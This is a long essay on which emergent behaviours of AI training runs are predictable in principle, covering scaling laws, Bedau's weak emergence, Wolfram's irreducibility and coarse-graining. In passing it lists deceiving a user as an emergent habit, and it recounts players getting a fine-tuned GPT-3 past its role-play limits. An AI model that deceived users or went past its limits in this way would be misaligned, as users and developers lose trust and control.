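# Which Kinds of Emergent AI Behaviour Are Predictable in Principle

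## What it means to call an AI behaviour emergent or unpredictable

A property is emergent when a whole has it but its parts do not. A gas has a temperature, for example, but a single molecule does not. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the word for abilities and habits that a system acquires in training without anyone specifying them, such as adding numbers, writing programs or deceiving a user. They often call the same behaviour unpredictable, but whether it can be predicted depends on what the forecaster knows. A behaviour may surprise everyone who has seen only the scores of smaller systems, even though someone who knows how the system works inside could calculate it.

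### Networks, training and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. These make up most of its parameters, which engineers count to measure a network's size. Most claims about emergence in AI concern large language models, networks that take in text and give a probability for each possible next word. Nearly all of them use the Transformer, a 2017 design that stacks many layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. For every word in the text, an attention head computes how much to draw on each earlier word and passes on a mixture of information in those proportions.

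Training sets a network's weights automatically, starting from random values. The training program feeds the network a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted the next words, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this with further batches many thousands of times. The measure of error is called the loss. For a language model, it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The value of −ln p is about 0.1 when p is 0.9, and about 2.3 when p is 0.1.

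The random seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights and sometimes with different behaviour. After the main run, developers usually fine-tune the network, which means training it further on a smaller and more selective set of data.

Programmers therefore choose the learning procedure, which then produces the network's abilities. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes in an explainer that all of a neural network's abilities are emergent in the older sense used in the study of complex systems. That is true, but it does not help distinguish one ability from another.

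Loss is the predictable part of the business. When developers enlarge the network, the training text and the amount of computation together, in the right proportions, the loss falls along a smooth curve. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law. In its simplest form it is a power law:

L(C) = a · C^(−b)

Here C is the amount of training computation, L is the loss, and a and b are constants fitted to models already trained. Taking logarithms gives log L = log a − b · log C, so the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and researchers can extend the line to predict the loss of a model they have not yet trained. If b were 0.05, ten times the computation would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The loss cannot fall forever, because some next words are impossible to guess. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and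 colleagues, 2022) points out that this randomness in the data, its entropy, sets a floor.

Users care more about tasks than about loss, and developers measure performance on tasks with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers and a scoring rule. A score is evidence of an ability, but sometimes poor evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) lists the reasons, including that the questions may have appeared in the model's training data and that changing the names in an arithmetic problem can change the result. Scores on single tasks are also much less regular than loss. Ganguli and colleagues compare task scores to weather and loss to climate. Loss averages over a wide variety of text, as a seasonal average does over days, while a single task covers a small part of what the model can produce, so its score can change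 quickly even when the average barely moves.

### The 2022 definition and the addition example

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to some threshold size, then rises well above that level. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this definition, along with the objection that the jump may come from the choice of metric.

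The usual example of emergence is three-digit addition. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and seven smaller versions of it on 2,000 random addition problems, and counted only exact answers as correct. The tests used few-shot prompting, which means putting some solved examples in the input without changing the model's weights. Models with fewer than about 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the problems right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Memorised answers do not explain the result. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 problems, and the model's mistakes included forgetting to carry a 1, which looks more like faulty calculation than faulty recall.

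Tests now use longer numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested whether consumer models could add numbers of up to 100 digits while writing down only the answer. Most already made errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

People often read more into the original figures than they support. OpenAI tested no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap, so the data cannot distinguish a sudden jump in ability from a steep but continuous rise. The onset, the model size at which the ability first appears, is also not a fixed property of addition. On a related arithmetic test, Wei and colleagues place it at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA, and they expect better training data to lower it.

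The definition is also weak at the words "so that", because an ability's absence from small models makes it unforeseeable only to a forecaster who has nothing but those models' scores. Wei and colleagues also looked at loss on six of their emergent tasks and found that it improved at model sizes where the scores were still near chance. This did not let them predict the size at which an ability would appear, but it does mean that the small models had task-relevant differences that the scores did not show.

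### Whether the behaviour follows from the parts

Philosophers have mostly asked whether the behaviour of a whole follows from full knowledge of its parts and how they interact, rather than how the system compares with smaller ones. The same behaviour can count as emergent by one of these tests and not by the other.

Take a sudden change that follows from the parts with a few lines of algebra. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, describes a random network of N points in which each pair has a link with probability p. Raise p slowly and at first there are only small clusters. Past a critical value one giant cluster appears that contains a sizeable share of all points. Let c = pN be the average number of links per point and σ the share of points in the giant cluster. A point lies outside the cluster only if none of its links leads into it, which for large N happens with probability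 e^(−cσ). Hence

σ = 1 − e^(−cσ)

For c up to 1, the only solution is σ = 0. Above 1, a second solution appears and grows quickly, reaching about 0.58 at c = 1.5 and about 0.80 at c = 2. Someone who measured large networks at c = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would find σ close to zero each time and would expect it to stay there at higher c. The giant cluster is therefore emergent by the standard of Wei and colleagues, even though we can use the equation to calculate where it appears and how large it gets.

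Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the everyday example of a program that fails until someone writes its last control loop. Its performance then jumps, but the jump is not emergent.

The GPT-3 data contain the opposite case. OpenAI's researchers also tested whether the models could restore words whose letters had been cycled round. Scores rose steadily with size, reaching 22% at 6.7 billion parameters, 28% at 13 billion and 38% at 175 billion. Because there was no flat stretch or threshold, the ability does not count as emergent under the 2022 definition. Yet nobody designed it, and the researchers learned of it by running the models, not by inspecting the weights. Krakauer and colleagues discuss an example in which size plays no part. A Transformer that had seen only lists of legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation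 of the board. They regard this as only a possible case of real emergence, because the evidence that the network uses the representation to choose its moves is weak.

Several recent writers want to keep the word "emergence" for this second question. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) reserves it for "global order growing spontaneously from local interaction". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) argues that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence as the physicist Philip Anderson understood it in his 1972 essay "More Is Different". That is awkward for the 2022 definition, because Wei and colleagues trace their idea of emergence to the same essay.

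Philosophers divide the second question further, into strong and weak emergence. Strong emergence is the claim that a whole has powers that do not follow, even in principle, from its parts and their interactions. C. D. Broad's 1925 version, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, concerns properties that nobody could deduce "even in theory". Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, accepts consciousness as the one clear case and doubts that there are others. He calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the low-level rules. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defines the term more precisely. On his definition, the large-scale state follows from the parts and the outside conditions, but it can be derived only by simulation, applying the system's rule of change step by step. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, defends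 an account of both kinds on which only weak emergence is compatible with physicalism, the view that everything is fundamentally physical.

There is little reason to invoke strong emergence for a program running on known hardware. A network's weights are stored numbers, and its output comes from a finite series of additions, multiplications and comparisons, each specified by the chip's designers. Given the same weights, input and random choices, a second machine can repeat the calculation. Parallel chips may add numbers in a varying order and so round them differently, but on Bedau's account such variations count as outside conditions, and the output can still be derived. A power that did not follow from these operations would have to change the result of one of them, which an engineer would suspect was a hardware fault. Bedau thought strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" in any setting.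 Chalmers, though sympathetic to it in the case of consciousness, listed neural networks among the systems whose high-level properties are deducible, "perhaps with great difficulty". Whether a network could be conscious is a separate question from forecasting its behaviour, which the arithmetic determines.

### Four sources of a forecast

If an AI system's behaviour follows from its parts, there are four places to look for what a forecaster would need to know to predict it.

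Component analysis tries to predict a network's behaviour from its structure, training rule and data, without first running it. For example, Wei and colleagues suggest that a task requiring l sequential reasoning steps might need a network with a number of layers proportional to l. Such an argument can rule out an ability below a certain depth, but it does not show that a deeper network will acquire it. Informal versions of these arguments can mislead. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the architecture or training objective was responsible, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that change, once it had 540 billion parameters.

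Extrapolation assumes that a pattern seen in other systems, usually smaller or earlier ones, will hold in a new one. Scaling laws are the standard example. Because the method works without an account of what the weights are doing, it cannot be used to tell when the pattern is about to break. People who extrapolate by judgement have a mixed record. CSET describes forecasting competitions that the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran with real money. The forecasts made in 2021 for the following year were far too low on some tasks, and those made in 2022 came much closer.

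A precursor is a measurable change inside a system that precedes the behaviour in that system. Suppose that midway through a training run, one attention head began passing carried digits along some time before the model's answers became correct. A researcher who recognised this change could forecast the ability. Recognising it is hard because someone must first have established, usually by watching earlier runs, that the change leads to the behaviour. Most precursors therefore rely on a little extrapolation. The falling loss that Wei and colleagues found is not a precursor, because they compared different models and did not follow one model over time.

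The last source is empirical monitoring, which means testing the system and observing what it does. This needs no theory, but it finds only the behaviour that the tester elicits. Ganguli and colleagues recount how the makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, after which players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic they liked. CSET adds that a test can generally show that an ability is present but not that it is absent, and that techniques discovered after training, such as asking the model to think step by step, can greatly raise its scores. Observation supports only the limited forecast that a system will probably repeat what it has already done.

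### What a forecast is about, and who could make it

Forecasts can also differ in whether they concern a behaviour's appearance, its onset or its strength, and success at one does not carry over to the others. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on a broad language test where guessing gives 25%, and that the version with 280 billion scored 60%. A forecast that a larger model would beat chance would have been correct but nearly uninformative, because it would not have included the size needed or the score.

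Forecasts also differ in confidence. If training runs with different random seeds give different results, the best possible forecast for the next run may be a probability, even for someone who knows the architecture and the data perfectly. Ganguli and colleagues cite work on reinforcement learning (training by reward) in Atari video games, where changing the seed alone made results hard to reproduce. A forecaster who gives an outcome a 70% chance has not failed if it occurs in seven runs out of ten, although the result of any one run may still be a surprise.

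The phrase "in principle" covers several situations that discussions of emergence often fail to distinguish. *Emergence* (2025), a survey across the sciences, collects wordings that range from "difficult to predict" to "possible in principle, but impossible in practice, to predict", and treats them as different claims. Four cases matter for an AI system. First, there might be no way to derive the behaviour from the parts, which would be strong emergence. Second, the behaviour might be derivable only by simulation, so that even a being with unlimited knowledge would have to go through the steps. Bedau insists that this is a fact about which derivations exist, not about human limitations. Third, a shortcut might exist that nobody has found, as the equation for the giant cluster existed before anyone wrote it down. Fourth, the shortcut might be known but its inputs unavailable.

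Only the first two are limits in principle. The first rules out any forecast from the parts, while the second rules out deriving the exact outcome faster than the process itself produces it. For a large training run, this means the exact outcome can't be known until about when the trained model is ready, though less exact forecasts may still be possible earlier. The other two are limits in practice, and they change with research and access. When a company keeps a model's weights and training data private, outsiders have to rely on extrapolation and testing, even if the company's own staff could easily analyse the components.

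## Behaviour that can be derived only by simulation

The only way to know a weakly emergent behaviour exactly is to go through the steps that produce it. Bedau developed this idea in 1997 for simple grid worlds and models of evolving creatures. He mentions neural networks only in passing, but each of the definition's few parts has a counterpart in a training run.

### The definition and its parts

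Bedau starts with a system of many small parts. The states of all the parts at one moment make up its microstate. A macrostate is a property of the whole system that depends only on the microstate, usually by averaging over its details, as temperature does. A rule turns each microstate into the next. External conditions are whatever affects the parts from outside. A closed, deterministic system has only one external condition, its starting state. In an open system the inputs are also external conditions, and if the rule involves chance, so is each chance outcome.

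A macrostate of a system is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from the system's rule of change and external conditions, but only by simulation.

The requirement that someone could derive P excludes strong emergence. The words "only by simulation" exclude anything with a shortcut, such as the giant cluster in a random network, whose size follows from one equation. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, gives the ideal pendulum as another case. Its position at time t is

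x(t) = A cos(ωt)

where A is the width of the swing and ω its frequency. The formula gives the position after a thousand swings as cheaply as after one. Simulation has no such economy, because looking twice as far ahead takes about twice the work.

### The Game of Life

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which John Conway invented in 1970. It runs on a grid of square cells. Each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours. All the cells update together, step by step. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a live cell survives if two or three were. Every other cell is dead at the next step. Nothing enters from outside, so the starting pattern is the only external condition.

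Some patterns in Conway's Game of Life are easy to forecast. In a two-by-two block, each live cell has three live neighbours and no surrounding dead cell has more than two, so the block never changes. A five-cell pattern called a glider returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Checking four steps is therefore enough to know that after four million steps the glider will have travelled a million cells, provided nothing gets in its way.

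The R pentomino also has just five cells, but it spreads irregularly, leaving debris and throwing off gliders. Bedau asks whether it grows forever, as a pattern called the glider gun does by emitting gliders without end. Running it shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps, in a state that just fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. The derivation ends with ordinary reasoning, since an observer has to recognise that the remaining patterns stay still or repeat, but there is no known way to reach that point without simulating the 1,103 steps.

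Bedau concedes that he has not proved that no shortcut around simulation exists. The claim that the R pentomino's limited growth is weakly emergent therefore rests on evidence, and finding a shortcut would refute it.

Glider spawning is a different kind of case. Bedau suggests counting a starting pattern as a quick spawner if, within 100 steps, it produces a glider that lasts at least 12 steps. For one particular random pattern there is generally no way to tell without running it. Of two random patterns that Bedau illustrates, one was producing a glider by step 26 and the other had produced none by step 115. Over many random patterns, however, the proportion of quick spawners settles down, and an observer can write it as a law:

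prob(X spawns quickly) = k

Here X is a random starting pattern and k is a number measured from past runs. Most random patterns spawn gliders quickly. If k were 0.9, a sample of 1,000 runs would fix it to within about 0.01 (one standard error, √(k(1 − k)/1000)). Someone who knows k can give the odds for a new pattern without running it. This is extrapolation, so the law covers only patterns drawn in the same way as the sample. It fails, for example, for a grid that contains only widely spaced blocks.

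Researchers who have observed many runs can also sometimes forecast the direction of a change. Bedau describes Norman Packard's model, in which creatures search for resources and their genes determine how they respond to their surroundings. At fixed mutation rates, populations did best around or just below a critical band of roughly 0.001 to 0.01. Bedau and his collaborators therefore expected that a mutation rate which could itself evolve would move towards that band, and it did. At step 333,333 of one run, they scrambled the behavioural genes of every creature. The average mutation rate rose sharply, then fell back as the population recovered. They could predict the direction of these changes from their hypothesis, but they had to run the simulation to find the course the changes would take in a particular population.

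Weakly emergent states are therefore predictable in principle, as Bedau insists. Unlike the properties Broad had in mind, they can be predicted with complete certainty by anyone who has the rule and all the external conditions and runs the system. Some philosophers would refuse to call this prediction, since the forecaster merely watches the thing happen. A sensible test is whether the simulation finishes before the event, because one that finishes alongside it is just an observation, not a useful forecast.

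### A training run as a weakly emergent process

The microstate of a network in training consists of its weights, together with any running averages that the training program keeps. In its simplest form, the rule of change is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t), B(t))

where w(t) stands for all the weights after t updates and B(t) for the next batch of text. The gradient ∇L lists how steeply the loss on that batch rises with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. The external conditions are the training data, their order, the initial weights and whatever else the random seed fixes. An example of a macrostate is that after 100,000 updates the network gets at least half of all three-digit addition problems right. The weights determine whether this is so, since anyone who has them can run the test.

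That macrostate can be derived by simulation, because the training run is the simulation. It is weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it, but nobody has proved this, just as nobody has for the R pentomino. For most abilities of large language models, weak emergence is a reasonable working hypothesis, since no known method calculates a model's test scores from the code and data alone. Some macrostates of some runs can be derived without simulation. If η is zero, for example, the weights never change, so we know without running the program that the network will learn nothing.

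Developers rarely do a full trial of a large run, because the trial would cost as much as the run. They use cheaper methods, and the definition helps to sort out what developers can learn from these.

| Cheaper run | What the forecast rests on |
|---|---|
| Same code, data and seed on faster chips | Simulation |
| The same with less precise arithmetic | Simulation, if the rounding errors stay harmless |
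| Only the first tenth of the planned run | Simulation up to that point, then a precursor or a fitted trend |
| Same network and data, other seeds | Extrapolation from a sample of runs, as with the gliders |
| A smaller network | Extrapolation across sizes |

A smaller network has different weights and therefore different microstates, so running it is an exact simulation of the small network alone. A forecaster can draw conclusions about the large network only by assuming that some regularity holds across sizes, an assumption that does not come from the update rule.

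Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, allows that a much simpler model can explain a complex system's robust patterns if most of the details make no difference to them. Thomas Schelling's models of segregated neighbourhoods leave out nearly everything about real towns, but keep residents' awareness of their neighbours' group and their preference for neighbours of their own. A small network might stand in for a large one in the same way, but only once someone has shown that the pattern doesn't depend on size, and abilities that are emergent in the 2022 sense do depend on it.

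After training, the weights usually stay fixed, but the system becomes open because users' messages are external conditions. An engineer with the weights can derive a chatbot's reply to a given message by running the model, but what the chatbot will write next month depends on messages that nobody has written yet. Bedau accepts that for open systems, prediction "in principle" may be the only kind available.

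### Whether the notion describes only ignorance

Behaviour that can now be derived only by simulation may have a formula that nobody has found yet. Before trigonometry, there was no formula for a pendulum's position, and a philosopher might have said that it could be derived only by simulation. Tabatabaei Ghomi asks what prevents a future mathematician from finding a formula for the ball in a pinball machine. In 1948, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that emergence in general reflects theories not yet found. Wilson argues that even if no shortcut exists, a limit on what people can derive is a fact about knowledge, and the macrostate could still be nothing over and above the microstate.

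Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, replies that some limits on knowledge come from the facts themselves. Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers cannot be paired off with the whole numbers, and more ingenuity would not change this. Likewise, if it is a theorem that no shortcut exists, no possible reasoner could find one. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, distinguishes the lack of a shortcut from the surprise people feel. One example is Langton's ant, a marker that moves over a grid, turning right or left according to the colour of its square and then changing that colour. Its path looks random for about 10,000 steps, after which it builds a straight track in a repeating cycle of 104 steps, apparently forever. A being that could compute the first 10,000 steps at a glance would not be surprised by the track, but it would still have computed those steps.

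This reply is good enough for forecasting. A forecaster needs to know only whether a shortcut exists, so Wilson's question about what macrostates really are can stay open. The pendulum example raises the more serious worry, because in nearly every practical case the evidence for weak emergence is that people have looked for a shortcut and failed to find one.

Berenstain also thinks that the 1997 definition is too broad. A grid of cells can pass from one random-looking arrangement to another that can be derived only by running the system. The second arrangement then counts as weakly emergent even though it contains no pattern. Berenstain proposes that a macrostate must also be algorithmically compressible, meaning that it has a complete description shorter than a cell-by-cell list.

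Berenstain illustrates this with a 12-by-12 grid that has 28 black cells. Listing every cell takes 144 bits. Berenstain counts 29 bits for a description that names only the black cells, but this leaves out the bits needed to say where each one is. A fairer method is to state the number 28 and then give the grid's position in a numbered list of all grids with 28 black cells. This takes about 106 bits in total, which is still fewer than 144, so the grid is compressible.

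How much the new condition excludes depends on how one measures complexity. Berenstain wants an objective measure and chooses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the object. By that measure, a random-looking arrangement that grew from a simple start is highly compressible, because a short program can specify the start, the rule and the number of steps. The condition excludes a random-looking arrangement only if its start was also random.

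*What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) may offer a measure that fits the intuition better, based on the translation from microstates to macrostates. An average has a compact definition that covers every microstate, but a glider can hardly be defined more briefly than by listing the cell patterns that count as one. The paper links the need for such a list to the feeling that a behaviour is surprising.

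Compressibility does pick out the kind of behaviour people want forecast. The statement that a network can add any two three-digit numbers replaces a table of 810,000 entries, one for each ordered pair. If a weaker network got a random half of them wrong, the exact list of errors would fail Berenstain's compressibility condition, and few people would want to know it in advance. But the condition has no bearing on whether a shortcut exists, because an ability can have a short description and still take the whole training run to derive.

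### Wolfram's irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, who studied cellular automata in the 1980s, made much of the case that there is often no shortcut to simulation. Cellular automata, such as the Game of Life, are grids of cells that change by a fixed local rule. The simplest ones Wolfram studied are single rows of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, which makes eight possible combinations. A rule assigns a next colour to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

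Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by their behaviour. In class one the row becomes uniform, and in class two it repeats a simple cycle. Class three produces patterns that look random, and class four mixes order with disorder. Wolfram claimed that outcomes in classes three and four can be predicted only by going through as many steps as the system does, and he called such processes computationally irreducible.

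Patterns that look random don't prove irreducibility. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives rule 90 as an example of class three, the class of rules whose patterns look random. Under this rule, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. The same relation holds over two steps for the cells two places away, over four steps for the cells four places away, and so on for every power of two. A cell's colour after 1,024 steps therefore depends only on the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right in the starting row. For other rules, such as rule 30, nobody has found such a shortcut.

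Some runs of a Turing-complete system are easy to predict, even though such a system can carry out any computation given the right starting state. Conway proved that the Game of Life is Turing-complete, yet two of its patterns, the block and the lone glider, are trivial to predict. According to *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023), it is straightforward to prove that any Turing-complete computation is irreducible, but a proof about what such a system can do in general does not show that every run of it is irreducible.

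Zwirn uses a stricter definition. Let f(n) be the state of a process after n steps. The process is irreducible if every program that computes f(n) has to compute values close to f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1) along the way, where "close" means that a very short calculation turns them into the true values. No program can then compute f(n) faster than the fastest step-by-step program. In 2023 Zwirn still described proving that even one process meets this definition as an open problem. Rule 110 and Langton's ant are candidates.

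### What irreducibility would rule out

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that even if Wolfram is right that a great many systems are irreducible, this would not make them unpredictable in the ordinary sense. Tabatabaei Ghomi supports this by examining what irreducibility might mean.

Wolfram's own writings come closest to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no single method works for all programs. If a program H could always give the right answer, someone could write a second program that runs H on the second program's own code, loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "loops forever". H's answer for that program would be wrong, so H cannot exist. Since the Game of Life can imitate any program, no single method can determine for every starting pattern whether it will settle down.

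This rules out a universal method but allows many methods that each work for a large family of cases. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that science has never required more. A physicist can predict an eclipse without a theory that covers every possible system.

A training run is even further from the halting problem, because developers set the number of updates in advance. The run is certain to stop, and completing it makes it possible to answer any question about the final network that a finite test can settle. *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026) points out that undecidability requires a system of unbounded size. A closed automaton with W two-coloured cells has only 2^W possible states, so it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. A long enough simulation can therefore settle even questions about its whole future, although that simulation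 may be far too long to carry out in practice.

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) connects undecidability with autonomous behaviour in complex systems. For an AI agent, this connection would matter only for questions with no time limit, such as whether an agent with unlimited storage would ever delete a certain file. Given the agent's weights and inputs, it is decidable whether the agent will delete the file within its first million actions.

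Other interpretations concern speed. Tabatabaei Ghomi uses the example of bacteria that each divide in two every generation, starting from one. Program A goes through the population and adds one for each bacterium present. Over n generations that makes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1

additions. Program B simply doubles the total n times. Program C calculates 2^n by repeated squaring, which takes a number of operations that grows only with the logarithm of n. For 16 generations, A needs 65,535 additions, B needs 16 doublings and C needs 4 squarings.

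A process can be predictable without a formula like C's, which jumps straight to generation n. Even if C were impossible, B could predict A's result long before A reached it. Some readers of Wolfram take irreducibility to mean the lack of such a formula, but that is a weaker condition than unpredictability.

Zwirn's definition closes this gap by requiring that nothing faster exists. Computer scientists compare speeds by how the number of operations grows as n increases without limit, ignoring constant factors. Tabatabaei Ghomi adds a program B′, which grows at the same rate as B but wastes operations in every generation. B and B′ are equally fast by the formal standard, but in practice B always finishes first and can predict B′. For up to about ten generations, even the inefficient program A is faster than B′. The guarantee that nothing is faster than an irreducible process therefore holds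 only in the limit of very long runs.

Irreducibility in this sense does not rule out constant-factor speedups, which matter a great deal in practice. A method that did the same calculation in a tenth of the time would give the result of a 100-day training run after ten days.

Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, looks for a firmer basis in computational complexity theory. The argument uses a result by Samuel Buss, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis about a collection of automata that all receive the same signal, 0 or 1, at each step. The signal depends on how many automata are in each state. If the signal rule names no particular state, for example "send 0 if every state has equally many automata, otherwise 1", a fast method can predict the collection's state at time T, with a running time that grows only as a power of the input size. If the rule does name particular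 states, the prediction problem is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis saw no better general method than simulation.

Huneman concludes that the difference between compressible and incompressible processes is objective, since it does not depend on anyone's abilities. Huneman assumes that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Huneman adds that the difference would remain even if this were false, because the conclusion needs only the weaker and widely held assumption that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though a computer can solve them with a moderate amount of memory.

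Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that NP-hard problems are hard only to solve exactly. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of towns. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a computer using every atom in the universe would need 10⁶² centuries to solve it for 100 towns. That estimate assumes the computer tries every route, and exact methods that skip most routes have solved much larger cases. Approximate solutions are easier still to find, and experimenters have got an amoeba to find them.

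Hardness results also describe the worst cases in a family of problems. A developer forecasting the behaviour of one network on one dataset has a single case, which may be easy.

Approximate shortcuts exist for cellular automata too. Coarse-graining, which merges neighbouring cells into larger ones, can turn an irreducible automaton into a predictable one, but it loses detail. Neural networks can find such shortcuts unaided. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reports on networks that had to predict an automaton's later states without enough computation to simulate every step. They learned to recognise moving patterns, such as gliders, and learned the rules for how these collide, which let them predict the later states approximately.

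### Prediction by degrees

Behind all these replies is the thought that prediction is not all or nothing. Weather forecasters have long had a way to measure this. The Brier score, which Tabatabaei Ghomi uses to make the point, is

B = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here n is the number of occasions, pᵢⱼ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome j on occasion i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 otherwise. With two possible outcomes, the score runs from 0 to 2, and lower scores are better.

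Tabatabaei Ghomi compares four imaginary forecasters over ten days on which it always rains.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Archangel | Rain every day, with 100% confidence | 0 |
| Cautious | Rain on six days and sun on four, with 60% confidence | 0.48 |
| Bold | Rain on six days and sun on four, with 90% confidence | 0.66 |
| Demon | Sun every day, with 100% confidence | 2 |

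Cautious scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 on each of the six good days and 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 on each of the four bad ones, which averages 0.48. Bold picks the same weather every day but scores worse because of overconfidence. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.5, which is only slightly worse than Cautious and better than Bold.

The same arithmetic can show how much simulation improves a forecast. If ten training runs differ only in their random seed and seven produce a certain ability, a forecaster who knows only that rate does best by predicting 70% for each run, which scores 0.42. A forecaster who simulates every run in full gets a perfect score of 0. If the outcome of each run is weakly emergent, only simulation can guarantee a perfect score, but an early sign that distinguishes some of the runs could still bring the score well below 0.42.

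No real science scores 0 on every measure. The reasons Tabatabaei Ghomi lists include noisy measurements, the limited precision of computers and small errors that grow with time. Atomic clocks and astronomical tables are also imperfect, but the things they predict still count as predictable.

### The dilemma for Bedau and Huneman

This leaves two standards of prediction, and Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks neither suits the defenders of weak emergence. If they demand perfect accuracy and certainty, irreducibility may guarantee that prediction fails, but prediction then fails for every physical system, and "emergent" no longer distinguishes some behaviours from others. If they accept ordinary scientific accuracy, irreducibility doesn't guarantee failure, and whether a behaviour counts as emergent depends on how much error someone will tolerate.

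Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that Huneman's account still relies on irreducibility to make the small scale unpredictable, even though it also requires an interesting emergent process to show stable patterns on a larger scale. Treating emergence as a matter of degree does not obviously help either. The philosopher Paul Hovda proposed measuring it by the amount of computation a derivation needs, but admitted that this amount depends on the formal language and on what counts as a step. This makes it hard to compare an economy with a tornado, but is less of a problem for neural networks, because their developers already count arithmetic operations by a common convention.

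The best reply, I think, is unavailable to a report on the weather but available for software.

Nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, so no storm can be predicted exactly, whatever its rule of change. But an engineer who controls the order of the arithmetic can repeat a training run bit for bit. Since exactness is attainable for such processes, we can compare them by whether there is a known shortcut to the exact result. Huneman describes a row of alternating black and white cells in which every cell changes colour at each step. To know its state at step n, one need only check whether n is odd or even. Rule 90 also has a shortcut, its doubling trick. For rule 30 and the R pentomino, nobody knows a better method than going through the steps.

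Many of these macrostates are also yes-or-no matters, such as whether the R pentomino grows forever, so a forecaster can't settle for a less precise answer. The forecaster can settle for less certainty. Someone who had watched thousands of small patterns might give good odds that the R pentomino would stop growing. That is compatible with Bedau's definition, which concerns derivation and allows for laws like the one about gliders.

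The concept of weak emergence still holds on these terms, but behaviour that can be derived only by simulation is not necessarily unpredictable. Huneman (2012) accepts a similar distinction in *Determinism, predictability and open-ended evolution*. The details of the process can be objectively unpredictable, but researchers can still make qualitative predictions about its large-scale behaviour by comparing simulations run with many different settings.

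Such predictions depend on a large-scale regularity. *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* argues that most data has no concise large-scale law, and that no general algorithm can reliably find the laws that do exist, even in a bounded system whose rule is fully known. People have to look for them case by case, as they did with the gliders.

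## How coarse-graining can make a complex system predictable

Anyone who knows the temperature, volume and amount of air in an office can calculate its pressure without tracking each molecule. This is an example of coarse-graining, which means describing a system by fewer variables, each standing for many detailed states. Laws that predict such variables from one another, without the underlying detail, make up an effective theory. Most ways of discarding detail do not produce an effective theory. For example, an astronomer who kept the planets' positions but discarded their speeds could not predict where they would be next month.

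### A test for summaries

A forecaster can predict a summary of a system's later state in two ways. One is to run the detailed system forward and then summarise the result. The other is to summarise the current state first and then run the summary forward, using a law that depends only on the summary. The summary is valid if both methods always give the same answer.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, applied this test to Wolfram's 256 rules for rows of black and white cells. They write it as

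P · f_A^T · a(0) = f_B · P · a(0)

Here a(0) is the starting row, and f_A updates the detailed automaton A by one step, so f_A^T updates it by T steps. P summarises a row by replacing each block of N cells with one coarse cell, and f_B is the rule of the coarse automaton B. The equation must hold for every starting row, and P must lose some information, since otherwise B would just be A in another notation.

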